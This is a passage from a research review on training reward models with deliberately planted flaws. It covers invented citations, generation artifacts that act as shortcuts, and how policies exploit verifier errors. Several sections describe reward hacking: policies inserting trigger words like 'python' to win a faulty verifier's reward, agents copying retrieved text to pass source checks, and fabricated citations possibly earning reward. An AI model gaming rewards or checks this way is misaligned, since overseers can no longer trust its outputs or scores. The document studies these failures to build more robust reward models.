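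The researchers also added the edited answers as extra training pairs, ranking each plain version above the original rejected answer. This lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9% to between 73.8% and 74.4%, though it seems a natural counterpart to adding style to rejected answers. The drop is small and may be chance, since the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs. Reweighting can't supply a comparison that the data lack. Planted flaws could add such comparisons while the sensitivity scores limited their influence, but Liu and colleagues did not test the combination.

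## Can a reward model learn to penalise invented citations?

An invented citation may be impossible to detect from an answer's wording, unlike a needless hedge or compliment. Suppose a user asks whether free entry brings more people into museums, and the answer ends, "Visits rose by about half (Harris and Cole, 2019)." The answer is good if Harris and Cole reported this and seriously flawed if no such paper exists, but the wording is the same either way. A reward model given only the question and the answer must therefore give both cases the same score, unless it has memorised the literature.

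Language models often invent citations this convincing. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes invented citations that combine real author names with fictitious titles, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes made-up articles in real journals. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyses 100 invented citations in 53 papers at a leading AI conference, where three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

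Web search doesn't guarantee that a model can check references well either. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 language models web search and asked them to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references. They were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The best model reached 56%, but it rejected 44 of the 50 valid references along with all the invalid ones.

### Three kinds of pair

Developers can plant a bad citation in three ways, and what the reward model learns depends on whether it can see the source.

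| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Lesson from the text alone | Lesson with the source or a search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real citation | Invented citation | Nothing general, unless the model remembers the source or the fake has a telltale style | Check that the source exists |
| No citation | Invented citation | Distrust all citations | Distrust citations that lead nowhere |
| Source that supports the claim | Source that doesn't | Little, unless the model remembers the source | Compare the claim with the source |

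If the reward model can't distinguish real citations from invented ones, pairs that compare the two act like tie pairs. Pairs in which an invented citation loses to no citation do more harm, because they can cause overcorrection. A developer could balance them with pairs in which a real citation beats no citation. In this mixture, fakes limit the score for citing just as wrong labels limit a margin. With 20% fakes, the best-fitting reward model adds 1.4 points for any citation, with 50% it adds nothing, and with 80% it deducts 1.4. The mixture prevents overcorrection on average, but with 20% fakes a policy still gets the same 1.4 points for an invented source as for a real one.

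### How people and judges treat citations now

Ordinary preference data may not discourage invented citations. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses users' votes between answers from models with web search. Citations that supported the claim raised an answer's chance of winning (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant ones raised it almost as much (0.27). Researchers seem to judge citations more carefully. When they compared answers to scientific questions in *SciArena* (2025), they preferred citations that matched the claims.

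Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, controlling for length and content. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when it had one standard deviation more citations relative to its rival. They also had four language models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. The one trained as a reward model, Skywork-Critic, penalised extra citations by 12.8 points, while two of the others showed no clear effect. So reward models don't all favour long reference lists, but penalising long lists separates real sources from fakes no better than favouring them does.

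Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested whether invented authority sways language models, a bias similar to the concreteness bias in OffsetBias. They took 500 questions about common misconceptions and had a language model add fabricated studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers, but left the right answers plain. Three language models then picked the better answer in each pair, first with an ordinary prompt and then with three remedies.

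| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warned about authority bias | After criticising its own verdict | After criticism from a specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

A warning in the prompt worked best for all three judges. It corrected 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes and made about three of its correct verdicts wrong, whereas self-criticism corrected only 28 mistakes. When self-criticism failed, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still called its original verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

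However, only wrong answers in this test have citations, so a judge that always picked the answer without one would score 100%. The gains may come from a general distrust of citations rather than better checking. A fairer test would include right answers that cite real sources. The accuracies also cover only the altered answers, so it is hard to say how many of the original mistakes the citations caused.

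### Does training make models invent sources?

If preference training rewards answers that look well sourced, a policy might learn to invent references. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, and registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. The study used 900 questions on US case law, academic research and medicine. A third have a well-known source, a third an obscure one, and a third none. Twelve checkpoints from three families of open models answered each question under four prompts. Each family had a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), one after preference optimisation and the final release.

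On the questions with an obscure source, the estimated share of answers containing an invented citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final models. Part of this is because tuned models cite more. For example, the base version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in 5% of its answers, and the final version in 76%. Most of the rise in invented citations had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward model.

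The prompt also made a large difference. Asking for at least two citations raised the share of tuned models' answers that contained an invention from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%. The original base models invented less when asked for citations, but Qwen2.5-72B, a base model Naboulsi added later, invented more.

Naboulsi's main hypothesis was that tuning would raise fabrication most on questions with obscure sources, where a real reference is hard to recall and a fake is tempting. The hypothesis failed, as fabrication rose no more on those questions than on questions with well-known sources. With 12 checkpoints, the study could easily have missed the predicted effect, but when three more were added, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The study did not test a hypothesis about closed commercial models because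 it collected no answers from them.

#### A preference model that counts citations

Naboulsi also built a small preference model that scores four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and journals look. Naboulsi trained it on answers from two of the families, then used it to compare base and final answers from the third. It preferred the final model's answer in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 51.6%, and 856 of those 904 pairs were ties. The preference was therefore almost entirely for more citations, with little sign that plausible-looking details mattered.

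Half of the training answers came from tuned models, which suggests that the preference model learned to favour whatever tuned models write. If so, the test shows that a citation count separates tuned from base answers in another model family. It doesn't show that a reward model trained on human votes would reward the same thing, and Skywork-Critic, which penalises extra citations, is a counterexample.

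#### A trace of the invention inside the model

The text may carry more information than a human reader can see. Naboulsi trained probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe trained on true and false general statements couldn't tell the model's invented citations from its real ones, scoring 0.434 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on citations scored 0.886 on new questions.

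The first result is a reason to doubt that planted factual errors will teach a reward model about fake sources. The second is more encouraging because a reward model built from the same language model as the policy would compute similar activations when it read the answer. Training it on pairs of real and invented citations might teach it to use those activations. But the evidence comes from one small model, and about one in five of the "fabricated" labels was wrong in a sample Naboulsi checked by hand. A policy could also learn to invent citations that the reward model can't detect from these activations.

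Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because a model that simply follows instructions to supply citations, even ones it can't check, would produce much the same results. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

### Training on bad citations

The closest experiment is by Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026). *FinRegQA-EU* used direct preference optimisation to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on questions about European financial regulation. The rejected answers contained four kinds of planted flaw. The policy's citations were then compared with those in the regulators' official answers using citation F1, which combines the share of the policy's citations that match with the share of the official citations that the policy finds.

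| Flaw planted in the rejected answers | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.245 |
| Citation of the wrong law | 0.251 |
| Citation of the wrong article in the right law | 0.231 |
| Citation of an outdated or not yet valid rule | 0.230 |
| Invented text, such as a non-existent article or threshold | 0.225 |

None of the flaws clearly helped. The test has only 100 questions, so these small differences may be due to chance. The training set was also small, at 359 pairs. The two answers in a pair already differed greatly in accuracy before the researchers planted any flaws, which gave the policy other ways to fit the labels. Rakhmasari and colleagues also describe discarding pairs in which the judges missed the flaw, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the most convincing fakes.

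The three language models used as judges gave their highest marks for citation quality to the model with the lowest citation F1 (0.181), even though they were given the official answer. That model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and produced 5.1 citations per answer, compared with 1.6 after preference optimisation.

Results are better when the reward model can read the sources. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) gave their reward model a legal question, ten retrieved passages and two answers. In some cases the passages didn't contain the answer, and the better response was to say so. The researchers collected answers from four models rather than planting errors, and had another model label the answers for support, correctness and completeness.

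One 8-billion-parameter model picked the better answer 59.3% of the time before training and 61.9% after training on these legal pairs. Length confounded the comparison, since refusals are usually shorter than unsupported answers. After the researchers rewrote refusals and rejected answers to balance the lengths, accuracy rose to 81.8%, and adding general pairs with retrieved passages raised it to 84.9%. The same approach raised accuracy on US housing law from 54.2% to 70.4%, but two other models gained less than three points there. Franzone and colleagues tested whether whole answers were supported, not individual references, and they didn't train a policy with the resulting model.

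### Rewards that check sources for research agents

Research agents search for documents and write cited reports, so a reward can use the documents they retrieved. The idea is several years old. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) traces it from WebGPT, which learned from human preferences between cited answers, to later systems that used a separate model to judge whether each quoted passage supported the claim.

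The simplest protection against invented citations is to limit what an agent can cite. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains an agent to find the paper that a passage refers to, and accepts only papers that the agent has retrieved and that appear in the Semantic Scholar index. This prevents the agent from inventing a paper, though it can still choose the wrong one.

It is harder to specify a reward for whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) counts a citation as relevant if the source supports "some key points" of the sentence, so a partly supported claim can pass. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward only if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents. An invented reference that none of the documents mentions could pass that check.

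Agents can exploit source checks too. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of copying retrieved text word for word, which guarantees that the source supports the sentence. In their method, a language model looks for such tricks during training and adds scoring criteria against them. They also used a separate reward for citations, but a run without it performed about as well, so most of the effect seems to come from the scoring criteria.

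Even a citation that passes a support check may not show where the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a model answer questions from five passages, then copied four words of its answer into a passage it hadn't cited. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary instead. On two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model moved its citation to the altered passage about one time in seven. Three agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct final answers, did so about as often, so this training had not made their citations more faithful.

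### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a separate reward model on invented citations and then trains a policy against it. Such an experiment could train four reward models from the same base model, one on each of the three kinds of pair and one on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Each would have two versions, one given only the answer and one also given the index entry and the cited passage. Testing them on papers published after the base model's training would prevent them from relying on memory of those papers. If a version given only the answer still detected the invented citations, it would have to be using some cue in the writing.

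The researchers would then train a policy with each reward model and count the policy's real, invented and unsupported citations. The number of invented citations would have to fall while the number of correct ones held steady, because a policy can avoid inventing citations by citing nothing.

Counting invented citations requires a very accurate checker. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first put the share of invented references in a set of survey papers at 17%, then corrected it to about 0.14% after finding errors in its own method. Suppose a policy invents one citation in 200, and a checker catches every fake but also rejects one real citation in 50. If developers used that checker as a reward, about four out of five penalties would fall on real citations.

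## Does the reward model learn the flaw, or the traces of how it was made?

A reward model that can't look up sources might still learn to reject a flaw writer's invented citations if some habit of the flaw writer makes them recognizable. The habit leaves a generation artifact, a trace of the process that produced the flawed answer. The reward model can then use the artifact to rank every training pair correctly without learning to detect the flaw.

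Suppose a developer takes correct answers to the museum question from a public dataset and has one model write all the wrong answers, using one prompt. If that model tends to finish with "I hope this helps!", the reward model can get every pair right by deducting points for the phrase. Let t be the points it deducts for the flaw writer's habits and f the points it deducts for a wrong total. The rejected answer always has both and the chosen answer has neither, so the margin on every pair is

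δ = t + f.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the sum of t, the reward gap due to the stock phrase, and f, the gap due to the arithmetic error. This means t = 5 and f = 0 fit the data as well as t = 0 and f = 5. The phrase is easier to detect than the error, so t will probably grow first. Once t reaches 5, each pair has a weight of about 0.007 in the gradient, and the reward model learns little about arithmetic from further training.

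This reward model causes problems when a policy trains against it. If none of the policy's answers show the flaw writer's habits, a total of £60 scores as well as £42. If some do, the policy can raise its score by dropping the closing phrase and keeping the wrong total.

### How planted flaws give themselves away

Length alone can sometimes distinguish deliberately flawed answers from ordinary ones. *Chainpoll* (2023), a paper on detecting made-up claims, rejected one dataset partly for this reason. ChatGPT's ordinary answers in it averaged 14 characters, and the wrong answers it wrote on request averaged 66. About 90% of the ordinary answers were under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the planted ones, so a rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more as planted would be right about 92% of the time on an even mix. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found a similar gap in 15,443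 pairs of answers to financial questions, where wrong answers averaged 76.5 words and right ones 35.0.

Wording can also reveal the label. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in answers that an assistant writes after calling a tool, such as a search engine. In one kind of flaw, the assistant offers to do something it has no tool for, such as booking a table. When they reviewed the data, they found that 99% of the answers with this flaw ended with a sentence starting "Would you like". Checking labels one at a time wouldn't reveal this, because an answer can have the right label and still contain the phrase.

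Good answers can also carry traces of how they were made. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. *AceMath* (2024) reports that accuracy there exceeds 95%, but that most reward models score about 30% or lower on RewardMATH, where the correct solution is a GPT-4 rewrite. RewardMATH is also harder because each problem has nine wrong solutions. This doesn't explain the whole drop, since a reward model that got each of nine independent comparisons right 95% of the time would still pick the correct solution 63% of the time. The difference in style between human and model solutions probably explains part of the drop, though the wrong solutions in RewardMATH may also be harder to fault.

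### What generated text did to a search model

The most detailed evidence on how such traces affect training comes from document retrieval. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, studied retrievers, which are models that turn a query and each document into lists of numbers and rank the documents by similarity. For each query, the training data contain one relevant document and several irrelevant ones, called negatives. The loss for a query is

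L = −log [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ/τ))],

where s⁺ is the similarity of the relevant document, sᵢ that of negative i, and τ a constant. A negative's weight in the gradient is its share of the sum in the denominator.

The researchers compared negatives that a language model wrote on request to real documents that share many words with the query. The scores below measure how well the retriever ranks documents, from 0 to 100.

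| Negatives for each query | mMARCO (Chinese) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 real | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated only | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 15 real, 3 generated | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| 15 real, 3 generated, with both remedies | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

The retriever performed very poorly when trained with only generated negatives, whereas even randomly chosen real documents used as negatives gave scores between 53 and 77. This is probably because every relevant document was real and every negative was generated, so the retriever could minimise its loss by recognising generated text. That didn't help in the test, where all the documents were real.

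The traces were visible before training. When Zhang and colleagues grouped documents by similarity, about 24% of the generated ones fell into groups made up entirely of generated documents. These were often vague background texts. Of 2,000 queries, 1,085 had such a document in at least one of three runs, but only 281 had one in all three, so the cause was mostly the writing process rather than the query.

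During training on the mixture, a generated negative started with 1.34 times the weight of a real one. By checkpoint 80, that had fallen to less than 0.5% because the retriever had learned to give it a low similarity. Yet the reported gradient from generated negatives grew from 0.91 to 1.42 times the size of the gradient from real ones. It also became less opposed to the relevant document's gradient, as the cosine between them rose from −0.73 to −0.24. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated negatives keep pushing the retriever towards telling sources apart, rather than becoming useless.

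The gradient figures are hard to reconcile with the loss, which multiplies each negative's gradient by its weight. For the gradient to stay large after such a drop in weight, a generated document's similarity would have to be about 300 times as sensitive to changes in the retriever as a real document's. The figures may not include the weight. A second set of measurements in the paper also gives a ratio of only 0.58 at checkpoint 100. The retrieval scores are better evidence of harm, since adding three generated negatives lowered them on three of the four test sets.

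Under the first remedy, the model writes a negative by listing the requirements that the relevant document meets and breaking one of them, while imitating the style of real documents. For a query about an event in 2019, it might describe one from 2017. This method cut the share of generated documents in groups of their own from 24% to 3%. The second remedy adds a term to the loss. The term spreads the similarities of generated documents over a wider range and keeps their total weight near their share of the negatives, here 3 out of 18. This makes it harder to tell from the similarity where a document came from.

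On TriviaQA, the mixture's score rose from 53.16 to 57.61 with better writing alone, to 57.11 with the extra loss term alone, and to 59.02 with both. Either change alone put the mixture only slightly above the 56.75 from real negatives. The real negatives were still needed, since a retriever trained only on the improved documents still scored 0.05 on Natural Questions and zero on TriviaQA.

These results apply to reward models only by analogy. A retriever processes the query and document separately, whereas a reward model reads the prompt and answer together and can check one against the other. In the retriever's loss, generated and real negatives also compete for weight within one sum, while each preference pair has its own loss. The retriever was tested without any generated text, but a reward model scores almost nothing else. A reward model that learned to penalize the flaw writer's style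 could therefore directly affect a policy that writes similarly.

#### Chosen and rejected answers from different models

A study of direct preference optimisation comes closer to reward modelling. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six policies to refuse harmful requests. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the policy itself wrote the rejected ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could tell the two sets of answers apart almost perfectly. After this training, 30% to 66% of harmful requests succeeded, depending on the policy. When the policy wrote both answers and a reward model chose between them, 1% to 29% succeeded.

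The labels explain part of this difference, because nobody checked that GPT-4o's answer was the better one. When a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool of 11 models, between 4% and 39% of harmful requests succeeded. This was still worse for every policy than using its own answers, but the gap was much smaller. The trace was also hard to remove. In a similar setup, Wang and colleagues started with a success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% when they matched the average length of the answers, 60% when they cleaned up the formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs with equal relevance.

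### A trace that training may not have used

A classifier can show that a trace exists, but not that a model uses it. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) tested these two questions separately on GooseReason-0.7M, a set of multiple-choice questions. Each question hides a passage from a real text, and the correct option is the original passage. A language model wrote all the wrong options.

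The first test gave a classifier only five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. The classifier scored 0.562 at telling real options from generated ones, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored about 0.58 for mathematics and science, but 0.416 for code, worse than guessing. Xin inspected ten of the code questions and found that the wrong options differed from the correct one by a single symbol, such as ">" instead of "<". Edits this small leave almost no difference in style.

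For the second test, Xin made a control dataset by having a model paraphrase every option, right and wrong, so that all of them were in a model's wording. For code, the model changed only names, comments and layout, since a full paraphrase might have fixed the planted bug. Xin then trained two copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on equal amounts of data, one with the original options and one with the paraphrased options.

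Both policies answered 900 new questions in three versions. Xin expected a policy that relied on the trace to do worse when one wrong option was restored to its original wording.

| Training data | Original options | All options paraphrased | One wrong option restored | Drop from restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.3% | 21.2% | 19.1% | 2.1 points |
| Paraphrased | 29.9% | 23.3% | 20.7% | 2.7 points |

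The drop was no larger for the policy trained on the original data, so there was no sign that training had exploited the trace. But this is weak evidence, because guessing among four options gives 25%, so neither policy had learned much in 60 training steps. The two drops differ by only about five questions, and each policy was trained only once. The trace was also faint.

The restored option is also questionable as bait. A model wrote it, like every other wrong option in the dataset, so a policy that had learned to prefer human writing would have no reason to choose it. A real passage from elsewhere in the source text would have been a better test. The control dataset is still worth copying. A developer could train one reward model on the original flawed pairs and another on pairs in which the same model has paraphrased both answers, then compare the two reward models.

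### Why OffsetBias can't separate the author from the flaw

Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem in OffsetBias. They suggest that their data may have worked by teaching models to reject errors, or by teaching them to reject the qualities of GPT-4's writing. GPT-4 wrote 7,460 of the 8,504 rejected answers, or 88%, while various other models supplied the chosen ones. The dataset fills in the combinations of author and flaw very unevenly:

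| | Sound answers | Flawed answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Few, if any | 7,460 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Few, if any | 1,044 |
| Other models and existing datasets | Nearly all the chosen answers | None |

These pairs include no sound answers from GPT-4 and no flawed ones from the other sources, so no analysis of them can divide the gain between t and f. Penalising GPT-4's style to some degree may even have been useful. Park and colleagues point out that GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers in other judges' training data, which could have trained those judges to favour its long answers. Correcting that preference would raise accuracy without making a model any better at finding errors.

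Two test results suggest that the models learned something about errors. The reward model improved by more than eight points on the planted factual errors in RM-Bench, where Liu and colleagues had the same model write both answers. Recognising which model wrote an answer can't help there, although recognising text written under an instruction to plant errors still could. The judge trained on OffsetBias agreed with human preferences on MT-Bench 77.9% of the time, compared with 73.7% without that training data. GPT-4 is the strongest of the six models in that test, so a general bias against its style should have lowered agreement.

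### Four tests for artifacts

Developers can check for artifacts in the data before training and in the reward model afterwards. The baseline in the table is a reward model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

| Test | Good result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier sees the answers without the prompt | About 50% accuracy, if the flaws depend on the prompt | Well above 50% |
| The flaw writer rewords good answers without adding a flaw | The reward model prefers the reworded version about half the time | It nearly always prefers the original |
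| A new flaw writer plants the same types of flaw | Accuracy well above the baseline | Accuracy close to the baseline |
| A new flaw writer plants types of flaw that were not in the training data | Accuracy above the baseline | Accuracy close to the baseline |

#### Hiding the prompt

If an answer charges three children £36 for museum tickets, only the prompt reveals the mistake. A classifier that detects such flaws without the prompt must be using something other than the mistake itself. But the sum "£24 + £18 = £47" is wrong whatever the question was, so a classifier can legitimately reject it without the prompt.

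This matters most for mathematics. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a reward model chose among 16 solutions to each problem. It raised average accuracy on four test sets from 64.4% to 66.5% when it could see the question, and to 66.1% when it couldn't. Most of the useful information was in the solutions. For flaws of this kind, the developer should use a classifier limited to surface statistics, as Xin did. The classifier should score about 50%.

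If the test reveals a trace, the developer can sometimes cancel it by changing the prompt. Ivanov and colleagues did this for two flaws that a classifier could identify by length. They kept each flawed answer word for word but changed the user's request or the tool's output so that the answer became correct. The same could work for the museum question. If a second version of the question says that children pay full price, £60 becomes the chosen answer and £42 the rejected one. Each answer is then chosen once and rejected once, so a classifier that doesn't see the prompt can't beat 50% on these pairs. Factual errors need a different remedy, because a false date is false under any prompt.

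#### Flawless rewrites

The flaw writer can also reword the correct museum answer and keep the total at £42. If the reward model nearly always prefers the original, it is penalising the flaw writer's style. The developer can then add pairs in which the reworded answer beats a flawed one by the same writer. Both answers share that writer's style, so t cancels and the margin is f. Adding pairs labelled as ties between the original and the reworded answer would also keep t near zero.

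Research on fake news offers a precedent. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on true articles by people and fake ones by both people and ChatGPT. One detector, RoBERTa-Large, correctly classified 99.9% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 24% of true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. After Su and colleagues added such paraphrases to the training data, labelled as true, the second figure rose to 91%. Accuracy on fakes written by people also rose, from 78% to 84%. This suggests that the detector had begun to rely on better signs of falsehood, but the comparison doesn't include true articles by people, so the detector may instead have become more likely to classify any human writing as fake.

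A model may write differently when asked to plant an error than when asked to paraphrase. The closest control is therefore to ask the model for a harmless change of about the same size, such as replacing "3 × £6" with "£6 + £6 + £6". The developer also has to check that the model hasn't added an error by accident.

#### New writers and new flaws

A reward model's accuracy can fall on a new flaw writer simply because that writer's flaws are harder to find. To check for this, the developer can train a second reward model on the new writer's flaws. Suppose the first model scores 90% on the familiar writer and 70% on the new one. If the second model scores 72% on the new writer, the flaws are just harder. If it scores 90%, the first model probably relied on traces of the familiar writer. Park and colleagues could have run a version of this test by training only on GPT-4's planted errors and testing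 on Claude's.

Testing a reward model on new types of flaw also requires a new flaw writer. Suppose a reward model is trained on wrong sums and missing steps, then does well on answers that ignore one of the user's conditions. It may have learned to check answers more carefully, but if the same writer produced all three types of flaw, it could get the same result by recognising the writer. If a reward model catches familiar types of flaw from a new writer but does no better than the baseline on new types, it has learned to detect only the types on the developer's list.

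## Do planted flaws match what policies later exploit?

A reward model could pass all four tests for artifacts and still fail when a policy trains against it. The tests measure how well the reward model detects flaws written on request, but a policy may earn high scores in some other way.

### Three levels of evidence

Most studies measure how accurately the reward model ranks held-out pairs of answers that the researchers collected beforehand. This is the weakest evidence because the answers do not change in response to the reward model's errors.

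Best-of-N selection is a harder test, because an answer that the reward model overrates can be selected. But the reward model can choose only among answers that the policy already writes. If one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that the reward model overrates, only about 3% of groups of 32 answers will include that phrase.

The strongest evidence comes from training a policy against the reward model and having a separate judge assess the results. The policies that Baldo and colleagues trained wrote 512 answers at each of 200 steps. In such a run, a phrase that starts out in about 1 in 1,000 answers would turn up about 100 times even if it never became more common. If the reward model scored the phrase highly, training would make it more common.

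| Study | Strongest test | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | Held-out pairs | Chosen in advance |
| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | Held-out pairs | Chosen in advance |
| RewardExplainer | Held-out pairs | Chosen in advance |
| Master-RM | Held-out answers | Modelled on an exploit |
| Chi and Wang's logic errors | Best of 8 | Chosen in advance |
| Edited image captions | Best of 16 | Chosen in advance |
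| Crome | Policy trained on ranked pairs | Chosen in advance |
| *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* | Policy trained by reinforcement learning | Chosen in advance |
| AdvJudge-Zero | Policy trained by reinforcement learning | Found mainly by search |
| *Prover-Verifier Games* | Policy trained by reinforcement learning | Found by search |

Only four of these ten studies trained a policy. Two of them found their flaws by searching for answers that fooled the reward model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* planted confidence scores rather than mistakes, and Crome's policy learned from ranked pairs, which lets a policy search less than reinforcement learning does. So none of the ten planted errors from a list and then ran reinforcement learning against the resulting reward model.

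Research on related rewards has the same gap. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly from verifiers, programs or models that accept or reject an answer. It counts only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

### How a verifier's errors affect training

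Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts a share a of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share b of good ones. A good answer then earns an average reward of 1 − b and a bad one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b.

If both shares are 20%, J is 0.6, so good answers still earn more, but the training signal is only 60% as strong. The policy can't learn to cause random errors, so they mainly slow its learning. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a J of 0.2. The policy still reached 72.0% on competition mathematics, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, but a policy based on another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

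When a verifier's error depends on some feature of the answer, a policy can learn to trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such errors into a verifier. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can mark correctly. Experiments with planted flaws usually put them in the responses. Putting them in the verifier meant the researchers knew which exploit was available and could watch whether the policy found it.

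| Error built into the verifier | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Learns more slowly but reaches similar accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Learns more slowly but reaches similar accuracy |
| Accepts any number close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off at 64.3% accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% accuracy |

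Accuracy reached 85.6% with correct rewards. Accepting bad answers did more harm than rejecting good ones, because a policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers a rejection. For example, one policy learned to answer in Chinese when the verifier rejected everything in English.

The policy levels off once it triggers the error in nearly every answer. Every answer in a group then gets the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing more about arithmetic. With "python", the policy inserted the word and also started to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, which displaced the reasoning that had produced right answers.

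#### Which exploits a policy picks up

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. It is the average advantage, under correct rewards, of the answers that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (1 / |S|) Σ A*(y), summed over the set S of answers containing t.

Suppose a policy answers the museum question four times and gets it right twice. The researchers divide by the standard deviation, which gives the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If "Certainly" appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its C is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. If "python" appears only in the wrong answers, its C is −1.

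The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if their C was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative C tended to disappear before they did any harm.

This suggests a better way to choose flaws than drawing up a list from general knowledge. A developer could sample the starting policy, find features already common in its bad answers, and check which of them the reward model overrates. The experiment is artificial, though, because its verifier accepted a trigger every time. A reward model that outputs a score may overrate a feature only slightly and only on some prompts.

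#### Fewer errors can still mean worse training

Egashira and colleagues also changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right number. For the museum question, this is like accepting totals from £42 to £46 instead of from £38 to £46. The restricted verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policies trained with it ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

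An incomplete set of planted flaws might push a policy towards the flaws it leaves out. For example, a reward model trained to reject totals that are too low might still accept ones that are too high, which would push a policy towards overcharging.

Accuracy on fixed answers can therefore be misleading, and Gupta and Joshi give examples in both directions. A policy hacked a process reward model that had resisted direct attacks. A judge that scored below specialised reward models on RewardBench trained better policies than those models did.

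Even training a policy can miss a weakness if the run is short. In another cited experiment, researchers built eight biases into a judge. Policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two, so a 50-step test would have found none.

#### Stronger policies make mistakes that are harder to catch

A reward model may also judge less accurately as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification*, in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. The comparison used different models rather than one policy during training, so it is still a hypothesis that reinforcement learning has the same effect.

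If the flaws a policy exploits change during training, planted flaws can go out of date. A policy might at first add £24 and £18 to get £47, then learn to add correctly but misread who qualifies for half price. Training the reward model on pairs with wrong sums would do little to help it catch the misreading.

### When planted errors matched the real ones

The self-correction experiment by Wu and colleagues is the closest test of whether planted flaws are realistic. Their planted multiplication errors included at least 95% of the naturally occurring errors, yet models trained on them still missed many of their own mistakes.

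The planted errors were close to the natural ones in frequency as well as kind. For 70 of the 100 natural errors examined from the model based on Qwen 2.5, the program that planted errors had more than a 15% chance of producing exactly the same one. The training data also contained about 100,000 wrong steps, so the models had probably seen many of their own typical mistakes labelled as mistakes.

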